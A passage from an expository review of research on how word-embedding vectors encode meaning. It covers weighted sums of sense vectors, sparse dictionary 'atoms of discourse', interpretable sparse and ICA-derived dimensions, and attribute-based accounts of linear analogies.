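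In a second test, Arora and colleagues checked the linear map directly. They averaged the contexts of each word over a sample of paragraphs and used regression to find the single matrix that best turns these averages into GloVe vectors. The fitted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the real ones when the sample had 250,000 paragraphs, and 0.96 when it had a million. Overfitting can't explain much of this similarity, because the matrix has only 90,000 entries and has to fit tens of thousands of words with 300 numbers each.

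The map also works on words it wasn't fitted to. In *A La Carte Embedding*, Khodak, Saunshi and colleagues (2018) used the first theorem to make vectors for rare words. They learned $A$ from common words, then applied it to whatever contexts were available for the rare ones. In one test, they held out 300 words, built a vector for each from its definition alone, and ranked more than 250,000 candidates by how close they were to the new vector. The word's original vector had a median rank of 165.5. Simply adding up the vectors of the words in the definition gave a median rank of 3,381, or 861 with stop words such as "the" removed. But in a different test, which used sampled sentences for each rare word, training word2vec from scratch with those sentences included did better than the linear map.

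Arora and colleagues tested real senses using WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups words into sets of synonyms. They built a vector for each sense of a word from its WordNet entry and measured how close the word's vector lies to the space those sense vectors span. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding, whereas five random directions would give about 0.13. However, a dictionary entry for "bank" is text about banks, so its vector would be close to the vector for "bank" under many theories. A cosine of 0.76 also leaves over 40% of the squared length unexplained.

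An independent study gives the best picture of how real senses are weighted. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used Wikipedia's hyperlinks as sense labels. A link from "apple" to the company marks one sense and a link to the fruit marks another. They sorted the senses into 34 broad classes, such as food and organisation, and trained one vector per sense as well as the ordinary one per word. Then they trained classifiers to read off a word's classes from three kinds of vector. With 300 dimensions, an embedding that takes account of word order and their strongest type of classifier, the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) were:

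- 0.842 for an equal-weight sum of the sense vectors
- 0.797 for the ordinary word vector
- 0.767 for a frequency-weighted sum

The order of the scores suggests that ordinary vectors give rare senses more weight than the second theorem allows, but less than an equal share. That fits the logarithmic account better, at least in direction. Still, classifiers became much worse at finding a sense in the ordinary vectors once it made up less than about 30% of a word's uses. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues describe rare senses as "swamped". Classifiers found rare senses much more successfully in the equal-weight sums, so putting several senses into one vector isn't in itself the problem.

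Together, these results are good evidence that a word's vector is a weighted sum of its sense vectors. But none of them involves a dictionary of atoms, and all of them could have come out the same way even if no two English words shared a direction.

### Why the sum doesn't identify the senses

The earlier word, with senses used 3 to 1, has the vector $0.75v_1 + 0.25v_2$, which also equals an even mixture of $v_1$ and the blend $(v_1+v_2)/2$. Someone with only this vector couldn't tell whether the word has a clothing sense and a sport sense, or a clothing sense and some sense halfway between the two.

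Sharing atoms across words should prevent an atom from representing the blend of senses in "tie", because few other words would use it. With 2,000 atoms, five per word and a vocabulary of 68,430, each atom is used by about 170 words on average, so an atom that only helps represent "tie" would waste one of the 2,000.

This reasoning adds an assumption that the theorems don't supply, which is that the clothing sense of "tie" lies close to the same direction as the clothing sense of "bow". Arora and colleagues motivate it with the random walk. A sense corresponds to a subject in which the word is likely, so the atoms ought to be the important discourses, and the team calls them "atoms of discourse". It is a sensible guess, but an atom found this way represents a topic that many words share, and it may be a crude stand-in for what one of those words means. (Whether 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions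 meet the known conditions for a unique solution is a separate mathematical matter.)

### How k-SVD finds the atoms

The team used k-SVD, a standard algorithm for sparse coding. Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths*, explain it clearly in their supplement. With the settings for the Wikipedia vectors, it works as follows:

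1. Choose 2,000 word vectors at random as the starting atoms.
2. Code each word. Find the atom that best matches its vector and subtract that atom's contribution. Find the atom that best matches what is left. Refit both weights together, subtract again, and continue until the word has five atoms.
3. Update the atoms one at a time. Collect the words that use a given atom, and subtract from their vectors everything that their other atoms explain. The leftovers form a matrix with 300 rows and one column per word. Its singular value decomposition gives the one direction that best accounts for all the leftovers, which becomes the new atom, along with new weights for those words.
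4. Return to step 2, and stop when the error is small enough or after a set number of rounds.

Step 3 never gives a word a new atom, so each word still uses at most five. Step 2 is greedy, so an early wrong choice can lead to more wrong choices later.

This compresses the original vectors from about 20.5 million numbers to about 1.3 million. The dictionary accounts for 600,000 of these, and the rest are five atom labels and five weights for each word.

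Arora and colleagues chose five atoms per word by experiment. With more atoms, some weights become so small that they are hard to tell from noise. Nearly all the weights were positive, although k-SVD allows negative ones. The discourse model would predict this, since the subjects in which a word appears should explain its vector better than those in which it doesn't.

### The atoms for "tie"

To see what an atom means, one looks at the words whose vectors are closest to it. These are the five atoms that the algorithm gave to "tie":

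| Nearest words | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt, sleeved, pants | the garment |
| season, teams, winning, league, finished, championship | sport in general |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching, scoreless, replay | a drawn match |
| wires, cables, wiring, electrical, wire, cable | fastening, perhaps |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone, coloratura | a mistake |

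The atoms capture the garment and the drawn match well, but two of them cover sport, none clearly covers tying a knot, and none covers "family ties". One atom's nearest words are all about opera singers, which doesn't match the musical sense of "tie", a mark in notation. Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong, which isn't surprising because step 2 keeps adding atoms as long as they reduce the error, even if the word has no senses left.

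The results for "bank" are worse. One of its atoms is about banking (hsbc, citibank) and one is about rivers. The nearest words to the other three are "believe, own, why", "masjid, chowk, bazar" and "hermetic, occult, freemasonry". A reader who already knows what "bank" means can easily pick out the two good atoms, but that knowledge isn't available to the algorithm.

The dictionary also contained meaningless atoms, around 100 according to the paper. Some appeared in the codes of a huge number of words, which suggests that they captured a general bias in the vectors. Others had no close neighbours, or had neighbours linked only by accident, such as the usernames of Wikipedia editors or the surnames of people called Albert. The team removed the meaningless atoms it could identify before running its tests.

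The remaining atoms are fairly specific and have some structure among themselves. When Arora and colleagues ran sparse coding again on the atoms, using 200 "meta-atoms" and representing each atom with two of them, the atom for biochemistry was a combination of biology and chemistry.

### Testing the atoms

If the atoms are really in the data, different runs of k-SVD should find the same ones. The team ran it five times from different random starts. About two thirds of the atoms in one dictionary had a counterpart in the others with a cosine similarity above 0.85, close enough that their ten nearest words tend to be the same. Matches this close can't arise by chance in 300 dimensions. Merging the five dictionaries and removing duplicates and unstable atoms left 2,376 atoms, and filtering out meaningless ones reduced this to 2,095. The overlap is also the team's main argument for a dictionary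 of about 2,000 atoms.

The overlap is evidence for the atoms, but a third of them did not recur. All five runs used the same word vectors, so the comparison tests the algorithm and can't show whether a new corpus or a newly trained embedding would give the same dictionary. An atom can also be stable without being meaningful. For example, an atom for the surnames of people called Albert could recur because it reflects a regular pattern in Wikipedia.

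The "police lineup" tests whether the atoms match senses that people recognise. Arora and colleagues took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total, and students wrote eight related words for each sense. For the tool sense of "axe", these included "handle", "wood", "split" and "chop". The algorithm then receives a word and 20 such lists, and has to pick out the lists for that word's senses from those for senses of other words.

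When the algorithm picked four lists per word, its precision was 65% (the share of its picks that were right) and its recall was 75% (the share of true senses that it found). Random picking would get about 18% and 20%. Among graduate students in science and engineering who took the same test, native English speakers averaged 85% precision and 79% recall, and non-native speakers averaged 74% and 54%. The description of the algorithm as "similar to non-native speakers" therefore roughly means that it found more of the true senses than they did, but a larger share of its picks were wrong.

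The comparison with people deserves caution because the distractors are senses of other, randomly chosen words, so a method that captures only the rough topic of each list can rule out most of them. Another weakness is that the scoring rule adds the match between a list and an atom to the match between the list and the word's own vector, and the second match doesn't use atoms. A run with only the second match would show how much the atoms contribute.

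Word sense induction is the task of grouping a word's occurrences by sense without a list of senses. On a standard benchmark from 2010, Arora and colleagues' method had an F-score of 58.6 with two groups per word, just ahead of 57.1 for the method of Mu, Bhat and Viswanath. With five groups, its V-measure was lower, at 11.5 compared with 14.5. Mu, Bhat and Viswanath's method clusters each word's contexts separately and shares nothing between words. Because it scores similarly, the benchmark shows that the atoms are useful but gives little reason to believe that different words share them.

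### Later uses

Researchers have since built on both halves of the paper, in different ways. The linear map can be used without the atoms, and political scientists have adopted it. *Embedding Regression* (Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart, 2023) uses it to compare what different groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, mean by the same word, such as "immigration".

Researchers in sociology and public health have also used the atoms. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues applied k-SVD to word vectors trained on reports of more than 300,000 violent deaths in the United States, and treated each atom as a topic. To label a passage, they estimated its discourse vector from a weighted average of its word vectors and picked the nearest atom. The topics include physical aggression, cleanliness, and one they call "everything seemed fine", with top terms such as "ran_errands" and "watched_television". They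 also placed each topic on a masculine–feminine axis. A topic's position on this axis correlated at 0.69 with how much more often it came up in reports about women than in reports about men, so the atoms reflect something about the deaths as well as the vocabulary.

They tried between 15 and 2,000 atoms and chose 225 as a compromise between how similar the top words of each topic are, how little the topics overlap, and how much of the variation in the word vectors the atoms explain, which was 63%. The remaining 37% is more than a hundred times what a sense with 5% of a word's uses would contribute under frequency weighting, so a dictionary of this kind could easily miss such a sense. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used the same approach on millions of news articles and social media posts about AI, and found that it could handle 100 to 200 topics before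 they lost coherence. These numbers are far below 2,000, but the corpora are narrower than Wikipedia and the criteria are different, and the right number of atoms seems to depend a good deal on what the researcher wants from them.

Researchers who tried to use atoms as dictionary senses had difficulty with fine distinctions. In *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) used atoms to help build WordNets for French and Russian. A couple of thousand atoms is very few compared with the number of synonym sets in WordNet, but when they used more than a few thousand, the atoms became repetitive. They therefore searched, for each word and atom, for a small cluster of words close to both. This could separate Fox News from the film company 20th Century Fox. However, each cluster is specific to one word and one atom, so the finer sense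 no longer comes from the shared dictionary alone.

Chang, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *xSense*, objected that an atom can be interpreted only by inspecting its neighbours. They replaced k-SVD with a sparse autoencoder, used the surrounding sentence to select the relevant entries of a word's code, and trained a second network to write a definition. Sparse autoencoders don't always separate senses either. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found that 18–36% of the autoencoder features in modern language models blend different senses of a word.

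## Sparse and independent dimensions as aids to reading word vectors

Many researchers turn word vectors into sparse codes to get dimensions that people can read and that still work in practical tasks, such as classifying questions by type or film reviews as positive or negative. These researchers do not claim to have found the senses or topics behind the text. On this view, a new set of coordinates is justified if it is readable and useful, whatever produced the original vectors.

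In *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024) give the usual definition that an embedding is interpretable if people can make sense of its dimensions. They note that most methods for producing such embeddings use many dimensions, with mostly zero values and no negative ones.

The reasons for this design come partly from psychology. People typically list 10 to 20 properties when describing a concrete thing, according to Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. Different kinds of thing have different properties, since animals have limbs and vehicles have wheels. A whole vocabulary therefore needs a great many features, but each word needs only a few. Those few are all positive, because it would be wasteful to remember negative facts, such as that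 dogs don't have wheels.

### Four ways to get readable dimensions

Murphy and colleagues put these ideas into a method they call non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE). It minimises

$$\sum_i \Big( \|x_i - a_i D\|^2 + \lambda \|a_i\|_1 \Big)$$

where $x_i$ is the input vector for word $i$, $a_i$ is its sparse code, and the rows of $D$ are the atoms. No weight in $a_i$ may be negative and no atom may be longer than 1, but the atoms themselves can have negative entries. The input is a compressed table of PMI scores from a large web corpus, with 2,000 numbers for each of 35,560 words. With 1,000 atoms, the average word has 51 non-zero weights. (This dictionary isn't overcomplete, since it has fewer atoms than the input has dimensions.)

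The codes are easy to read. The largest weight for "motorbike", 0.69, is on a dimension whose top words include "bike" and "harley". Its next largest weights are on a dimension with "canoe", "raft" and "scooter" (0.35) and on dimensions about car dealers (0.15), accident lawyers (0.10) and motor racing (0.08). By contrast, in a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the same kind of data, the strongest dimension for "pear" had "action, records, government" among its top words.

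Faruqui and colleagues start from already trained word vectors and use nearly the same objective, with a small extra penalty on the size of the dictionary's entries. They use ten or twenty atoms for every input dimension. Weights can be negative in their main version. They also make a binary version by requiring nonnegative weights and then replacing every positive weight with 1, so that a word either has a feature or lacks it.

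The third method, *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017), uses an autoencoder to turn a word's 300 numbers into 1,000, each between 0 and 1. It has two sparsity penalties. The first applies to any dimension whose average value over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A dimension could avoid this penalty by taking the value 0.15 for every word, which would make it useless to a reader. The second penalty therefore adds $z(1-z)$ for each value $z$. This is zero when $z$ is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5, so it pushes each dimension to be fully on for some words and off for the rest. About 85% of the values end up as zero, which still leaves a word with around 150 active dimensions.

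Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, does without a learned dictionary. (Adly Templeton was later the first author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*.) The atoms are the vectors of 3,000 common words, plus 11 mostly grammatical directions, such as the average of all noun vectors. Only the weights remain to be found, and every dimension comes with a label. Leaving out the grammatical terms, the equation for "carbon" begins

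$$\text{carbon} = 0.79\,\text{nitrogen} + 0.30\,\text{fossil} + 0.13\,\text{wood} + 0.11\,\text{global} + \dots$$

The surname "Coulson" is represented mostly by the dimension labelled "hacking", with a weight of 0.85, presumably because of the British phone-hacking scandal. The labels are convenient, but they also make it obvious that these codes depend on the topics in the training text.

### The word intrusion test

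To measure how readable a dimension is, researchers usually take the four or five words that rank highest on it, add an intruder that doesn't belong, and ask people to find it. The intruder ranks in the bottom half on this dimension but, in most versions, in the top 10% on another. One of Murphy and colleagues' questions was "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", where "quickly" is the intruder among parts of a house. A random guess is right one time in six with these six words, and 20% of the time in the other studies, which used five.

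The example also shows a weakness of the test. "Quickly" is the only adverb, so a judge could pick it out without noticing that the list is about houses.

The table gives the share of intruders that the judges found. Templeton's input was fastText, a successor to word2vec.

| Study | Input | Before | Faruqui's method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | PMI table, 300 dimensions | 46% (SVD) | – | 92% (NNSE) |
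| Faruqui and colleagues | four embeddings | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues | GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% (SPINE) |
| Subramanian and colleagues | word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% (SPINE) |
| Templeton | fastText | 31% | 77% | 80%, or 84% with the label shown |

(In their text, Faruqui and colleagues describe the rise from 57% to 71% as a rise in agreement between judges. Their table shows that it is accuracy, and that agreement rose from 70% to 77%.)

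In every study, the sparse dimensions did better than the ones they replaced. But the scores for Faruqui's method run from 28% to 77%, so the details of the test matter a lot. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set of vectors. Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of their 1,000 dimensions at random, and gave Faruqui's method 1,000 dimensions instead of its usual 3,000. Templeton used 3,000, kept only common lower-case words, and took the intruder from anywhere in the bottom half of the ranking. It therefore makes much more sense to compare scores within a study than across studies.

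Even a comparison within one study may be unfair. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic score for how coherent the top words are, whereas Faruqui and colleagues chose theirs using a test of word similarity. Some of SPINE's large lead must come from tuning on a measure close to the one used in the final evaluation. The lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it, and all three judges agreed on 47–48% of the SPINE questions, compared with 21–28% for Faruqui's method.

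### Do the new dimensions work in practice?

Faruqui and colleagues tested their codes on one word-similarity test and six classification tasks. The average score over four embeddings rose by 4.2 points, from 71.0 to 75.2. Most of the gain came from the two weakest embeddings, which had only about 50 numbers per word and improved by 5.3 and 6.7 points, while GloVe improved by 3.2 and skip-gram by 1.4. The yes-or-no codes raised the average slightly more, by 4.8 points.

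Sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain. When Faruqui and colleagues made the original vectors sparse by simple thresholding, without adding dimensions, the average fell to between 69 and 70.

The codes can beat the dense vectors they came from, even though the method computes each code from the dense vector alone. This is probably because the tests use simple classifiers, which add up weighted inputs. Such a classifier can draw distinctions with 3,000 well-chosen features that it can't draw with 300 raw numbers. Templeton's results support this explanation. On film reviews, the original vectors gave an accuracy of 85.4%, and codes with about 20 non-zero weights gave 86.5%. Vectors rebuilt from those codes gave only 83.0%, so the codes had lost information but held the rest in a form that suited the classifier. A gain like this is useful, but it doesn't depend on having found the right directions.

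Performance tends to drop on tasks that rely on the exact geometry of the vectors. On word analogies, Templeton's accuracy fell from 88% to 20%. Most of that loss came from reconstruction error, since the rebuilt vectors scored only 33%. SPINE lowered word2vec's score for word similarity from 68.4 to 62.8 but raised its accuracy at classifying questions from 88.4% to 92.4%. At its best, NNSE roughly matched SVD, both on tests of word meaning and at predicting the brain activity of nine people as they thought about everyday objects. It needed about 1,000 dimensions to do so, while SVD needed 200 to 300 for the tests of meaning.

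More readable dimensions can also be less useful. With word2vec as input, Faruqui's codes beat SPINE's on five of seven tasks, although judges found SPINE's dimensions far easier to read. Subramanian and colleagues found that using 2,000 or more dimensions made SPINE even more readable but severely reduced its task performance. They point out that the extreme case is one dimension per word, which anybody could read but would be nearly useless. On the pragmatic view, then, the best set of dimensions depends on what someone wants to do with them.

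### What a coherent list of words shows

The axes of GloVe and word2vec score 23% and 26% on the intrusion test, barely above chance, so not every direction in the space has a coherent list of top words. When a method finds hundreds of directions with coherent lists, it has found some real structure, namely groups of words with similar vectors.

But directions of this kind are easy to find, because a direction pointed at almost any common word will have that word's neighbours at the top of its list. Templeton's dimensions work roughly this way. A selection rule picked 3,000 words for being similar to many other words and different from one another, and nobody thinks that English is built out of those words in particular. Yet judges found 80% of the intruders in Templeton's lists and 77% in lists from a learned dictionary for the same vectors, a difference within the margin of error. Both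 dictionaries pass the test, so we can't use it to determine which of them, if either, contains the directions that generated the data.

Prouteau and colleagues get readable dimensions from a network that links words which occur together, rather than by looking for hidden directions. They split the network into communities of closely linked words and describe each word by how its links are spread over the communities. On the British National Corpus, these vectors matched or beat SPINE on three tests of word similarity.

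Another problem is that the test covers very few words. A dimension of NNSE with 1,000 atoms is active for 1,818 words on average, and the judges see five of them. The others could share the same theme or have several different ones. Even a label that comes with the dimension can mislead. One of Templeton's classifiers counted the dimension labelled "shall" in favour of a film. The label doesn't explain why, but the dimension's top words are "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". It seems to capture formal, old-fashioned writing, which is probably rare in angry reviews.

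Readable dimensions may not recur when the same method runs twice. Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, trained SPINE twice and found that the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. The order of the dimensions is arbitrary, and they don't explain how they matched them between runs, so this figure is only a rough indication. They also point out a more general problem. When several atoms are strongly correlated, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps is largely arbitrary. So if "nitrogen" appears in the equation for "carbon" and a similar element doesn't, a reader can't conclude much from that absence.

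### A rotation that the data can fix

Independent component analysis (ICA) also produces readable axes, but it chooses them in a principled way. The usual illustration is a room where several people are talking and several microphones each record a mixture of the voices, which ICA tries to separate. For word vectors, the model is $X = AS$, where each column of $X$ is a word vector, each row of $S$ is a hidden feature, and the matrix $A$ mixes the features. The features must be statistically independent, so knowing a word's value on one gives no information about its value on another.

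The method first whitens the data, rescaling it so that it has variance 1 in every direction and the coordinates are uncorrelated. Whitened data stay whitened under any rotation, so variances and correlations can't help with the choice of axes. The method therefore searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from normally distributed as possible. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the least normal axes should be the unmixed ones.

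For example, take two independent features that are 0 for 90% of words, $\sqrt{10}$ for 5% and $-\sqrt{10}$ for the other 5%. Each has variance 1, and the average of its fourth power is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that each new coordinate is $(s_1 \pm s_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The variance is still 1, but the average fourth power drops to 6.5, closer to the value of 3 for a normal variable. Rotating until the average fourth power is as large as possible recovers the original features. If the features were normal, it would be 3 at every angle, and no method could find the original axes, because a cloud of independent normal variables with equal variance looks the same from every direction.

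Unlike sparse coding, ICA also gives results that don't depend on the coordinate system, which word2vec and GloVe leave arbitrary. Whitening undoes any stretching of the space, and the search for a rotation then ends at the same axes, apart from their order and sign.

However, ICA can find only a limited number of features. It rotates the existing axes of the space, so 300-dimensional vectors give at most 300 features. If about 2,000 atoms of discourse had generated the vectors, ICA would have to miss most of them or blend them together. It can also return too many features, because the program always produces as many components as the user requests and fills any spare ones with noise.

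Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, applied ICA to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. In about 360 components, most of the words with strong scores fell on the same side of zero. The other 160 or so had no such pattern and appeared to be mainly noise. Because ICA allows both positive and negative values, the one-sided components give some support to the idea that a word either has a feature or lacks it.

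On the intrusion test, people found 42% of the intruders for the ICA components, compared with 31% for the original dimensions. Musil and Mareček tested both ends of every component, but usually only one end is interpretable, so even perfect components would score only about 60%, including lucky guesses.

Components can also be combined by multiplying them. The top words for "sound" times "animals" include "growl", "barking" and "purr", while "sound" times "door" gives "click", "clang" and "creak". But one component represents the surnames of famous people called David, which is a real pattern in news text but hard to call part of what any of those names means.

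### Axes shared across languages and runs

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, then matched the axes using translated words. Many axes, such as those for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals, had clear counterparts in every language. The team found similar matches with the context-dependent vectors of the language model BERT and with vectors from image models. On each axis, a few words lie far from the rest. The vector for a word such as "ferrari" is roughly the sum of an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things.

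They tested the match by translating English words into five other languages, taking the nearest vector on the matched axes as the translation. The first answer was right 19% of the time with ICA and less than 1% of the time with principal components analysis. A linear map fitted to known translations reached 85%. With a second set of vectors, which other researchers had already aligned across languages, ICA reached 43%.

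The team then applied a different random rotation and rescaling to the vectors of each language. ICA's accuracy hardly changed, as the theory predicts. The accuracy of a method that learns only a rotation from known translations fell from 85% to 19%.

This is the best evidence so far that some directions in word vectors are more than an accident of one training run, but it is weaker evidence that they are the true sources. The 85% result shows that the vectors of one language are roughly a linear transformation of those of another, so any method unaffected by linear transformations should find roughly the same axes in both, whether or not those axes generated the vectors. The match does show that the data favour a particular rotation. If the vectors were normally distributed, ICA would choose its axes arbitrarily in each language and they wouldn't correspond.

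Not all 300 axes are reliable. ICA starts from a random position, so different runs can give different results. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times on each of three languages and grouped similar components across runs. They scored each group by how much more similar its members are to each other than to components outside it. Out of 300 groups per language, 118 scored above 0.8 for English, 104 for Chinese and 64 for Japanese. As with the repeated runs of k-SVD, the vectors were the same each time, so this tests only the algorithm's consistency.

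They then used statistical tests to match components between languages, and found 47 clusters, of which 26 included all three languages. The themes included religion, film and the army. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar enough, but agreed only moderately more than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa measures agreement among the judges, so this figure mainly shows that the matches were often debatable, though Li and colleagues read it as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement.

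### The components are not independent

ICA finds the most independent axes available, but these may still be far from independent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, checked this by squaring each word's value on two components, multiplying the squares, and averaging over all the words:

$$E(S_i^2 S_j^2)$$

Since every component has variance 1, the result should be 1 if the two are independent. It was 1.93 for "dishes" and "beer", 2.32 for "dna" and "acid", and 0.99 for "dishes" and a component about statesmen and astronomers. Whitening makes the ordinary correlation between any two components zero, but a word with an extreme value on "dna" is still unusually likely to have an extreme value on "acid".

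These dependencies tend to link components with similar meanings. For each of 100 components, Oyama and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to compare its most dependent partner with a partner from the least dependent 30%. GPT-4o mini rated the most dependent partner closer in meaning 69% of the time and the other 27% of the time.

Oyama and colleagues use the leftover dependence to map related components, but it is a serious problem for recovering the original features. The argument that ICA finds those features assumes that they are independent. If they aren't, the least Gaussian axes may differ from the true ones. More data or a better search wouldn't help, because the dependence comes from the words themselves. For example, "ribose" and "deoxyribose" contribute most to the dependence between the "dna" and "acid" components, and they have high values on both because they belong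 to both genetics and chemistry.

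## Accounts that need no sparsity: attributes and correlated words

Word vectors could have meaningful directions even if no word had a sparse code. Several recent papers derive analogies, topics and maps from how often words occur together, without assuming any atoms. If these papers are right, such patterns are weak evidence for atoms, and sparse coding might decompose the space into the wrong directions.

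### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe every word by $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, female or not female. Word $i$ has a value $\alpha_{i,k}$ of +1 or −1 on attribute $k$. In the simplest version, each attribute is +1 half the time and every combination of values is a word. Agreement on attribute $k$ multiplies two words' chance of occurring together by $1+s_k$, and disagreement multiplies it by $1-s_k$, where the strength $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1. The attributes act independently, so the factors multiply:

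$$\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)} = \prod_{k=1}^{d}\big(1+s_k\,\alpha_{i,k}\,\alpha_{j,k}\big)$$

PMI is the logarithm of this ratio, which turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Each term has only two possible values, one for agreement and one for disagreement, so we can write it as a midpoint plus or minus half the gap:

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\big(\delta_k + \gamma_k\,\alpha_{i,k}\,\alpha_{j,k}\big), \qquad \delta_k = \tfrac12\log(1-s_k^2), \qquad \gamma_k = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

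Suppose there are two attributes, royal and female, both with a strength of 0.5. Agreement contributes $\ln 1.5 = 0.405$ and disagreement $\ln 0.5 = -0.693$, so each attribute adds −0.144 plus or minus 0.549. The PMI of "king" with each of the four possible words is then:

| Paired with "king" | Royal | Female | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | agree | agree | 0.81 |
| queen | agree | disagree | −0.29 |
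| man | disagree | agree | −0.29 |
| woman | disagree | disagree | −1.39 |

The two midpoints add up to −0.29 for every pair, so their sum doesn't depend on the words. The remainder is 0.549 times the dot product of the two attribute lists. Vectors with coordinates of ±0.74 (the square root of 0.549) reproduce it exactly. "King" is (0.74, −0.74), "man" is (−0.74, −0.74) and "woman" is (−0.74, 0.74). "King" minus "man" plus "woman" is therefore (0.74, 0.74), which is exactly the vector for "queen".

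The same argument works for any number of attributes. With eight, there are 256 words and 65,536 entries in the PMI table, but every column is a weighted sum of the same nine columns, eight made of +1s and −1s and one constant, so the table has rank at most 9. The attributes don't have to be equally strong. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, each word adds a term of its own to the sum, but the rank is still at most 9 and the analogies are still exact.

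The logarithm is essential here because the raw ratios for the four words have an extra eigenvector, the product of the two attributes, which is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". On that coordinate, king minus man plus woman gives −3, while "queen" has +1. If the embedding includes this coordinate, the sum lands closer to "king" and "woman" than to "queen".

### Dense codes and the choice of axes

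In this model every word has a value for every attribute, so the code is completely dense. "Carrot" has to be non-royal, just as "king" has to be royal, and both values affect co-occurrence equally. Korchinski and colleagues got the idea from psychology experiments in which people describe things by their features. Murphy and colleagues used the same kind of evidence to argue for sparse codes.

Sparse coding can recover the wrong features from such data. In the example with four words, "queen" and "man" lie at opposite ends of one diagonal, and "king" and "woman" at opposite ends of the other. Each word needs only one non-zero weight, of about ±1.05, if the atoms are the diagonals, but two if they are the true attributes. Both dictionaries reconstruct the words perfectly, so sparse coding would produce the diagonals, which mix royalty with gender. A larger vocabulary wouldn't fit on so few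 lines, but its sparsest description could still differ from the true one.

Eigenvectors don't necessarily find the attributes either. In the example, both attributes have an eigenvalue of 4 × 0.549, or 2.20, so any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane is equally valid. If the gender attribute's strength were 0.3, its eigenvalue would be 1.24 and the axes would be fixed. So eigenvectors isolate single attributes only if the strengths differ. Analogies work in both cases because they don't depend on the choice of axes. ICA could find the attributes even with equal strengths, because the average fourth power is 1 along the true axes and 2 along the diagonals, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 3.

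In an appendix, Korchinski and colleagues add a neutral value, 0, for attributes that don't apply to a word. The contrast between +1 and −1 still has its own eigenvector, and a new, weaker one separates neutral words from the rest. The code could be sparse if most attributes were neutral for most words. The model therefore shows that analogies don't require sparsity, but it doesn't rule sparsity out.

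### The objection to isotropy

Korchinski and colleagues also criticise the random-walk model. If PMI were an inner product of isotropic vectors, its main eigenvalues would be nearly equal. For 68,430 random vectors of equal length in 300 dimensions, they would all lie within about 14% of their average. In real PMI tables, the eigenvalues vary widely. The attribute model allows for this variation because its eigenvalues depend on the strengths of the attributes. Korchinski and colleagues add that the leading eigenvectors are related to the meanings that analogies test, which would be odd if the space had no preferred directions.

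Arora and colleagues could reply that they claim isotropy only "in the bulk", and that the PMI theorem also holds under their weaker assumptions. But their own trained vectors are far from isotropic. Eigenvalues are squared singular values, so the smallest eigenvalue is only about a tenth of the average.

Another possible reply relies on the Gaussian variant of the walk, which Arora and colleagues use for word senses. It lets the discourse vary more in some directions than in others, which would make the PMI eigenvalues unequal even if the word vectors were isotropic. But this probably explains little of the spread in practice. In that variant, the trained GloVe and word2vec vectors are a linear transformation of the model's own vectors, and Arora and colleagues found that the transformation is close to a plain rescaling. The unevenness must then come mostly from the word vectors themselves,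 which is evidence against the original assumption that they are random draws.

### Tests on Wikipedia

To test their model, Korchinski and colleagues built vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia counts and scored them on the 19,544 questions of Google's analogy test. They used the leading eigenvectors of either the raw ratios or their logarithms, after adding 0.01 to each ratio to avoid infinite logarithms. The logarithms gave better accuracy, which levelled off as the number of dimensions grew.

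They then removed the direct evidence for each relation. For gender, they set the PMI of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and all similar pairs to zero. Accuracy hardly fell. In the model, this is because the change affects only 256 of the 65,536 PMI entries when there are eight attributes, too few to move the main eigenvectors much. In simulations with 12 attributes, analogies also still worked with 85% of the words randomly deleted and moderate noise added.

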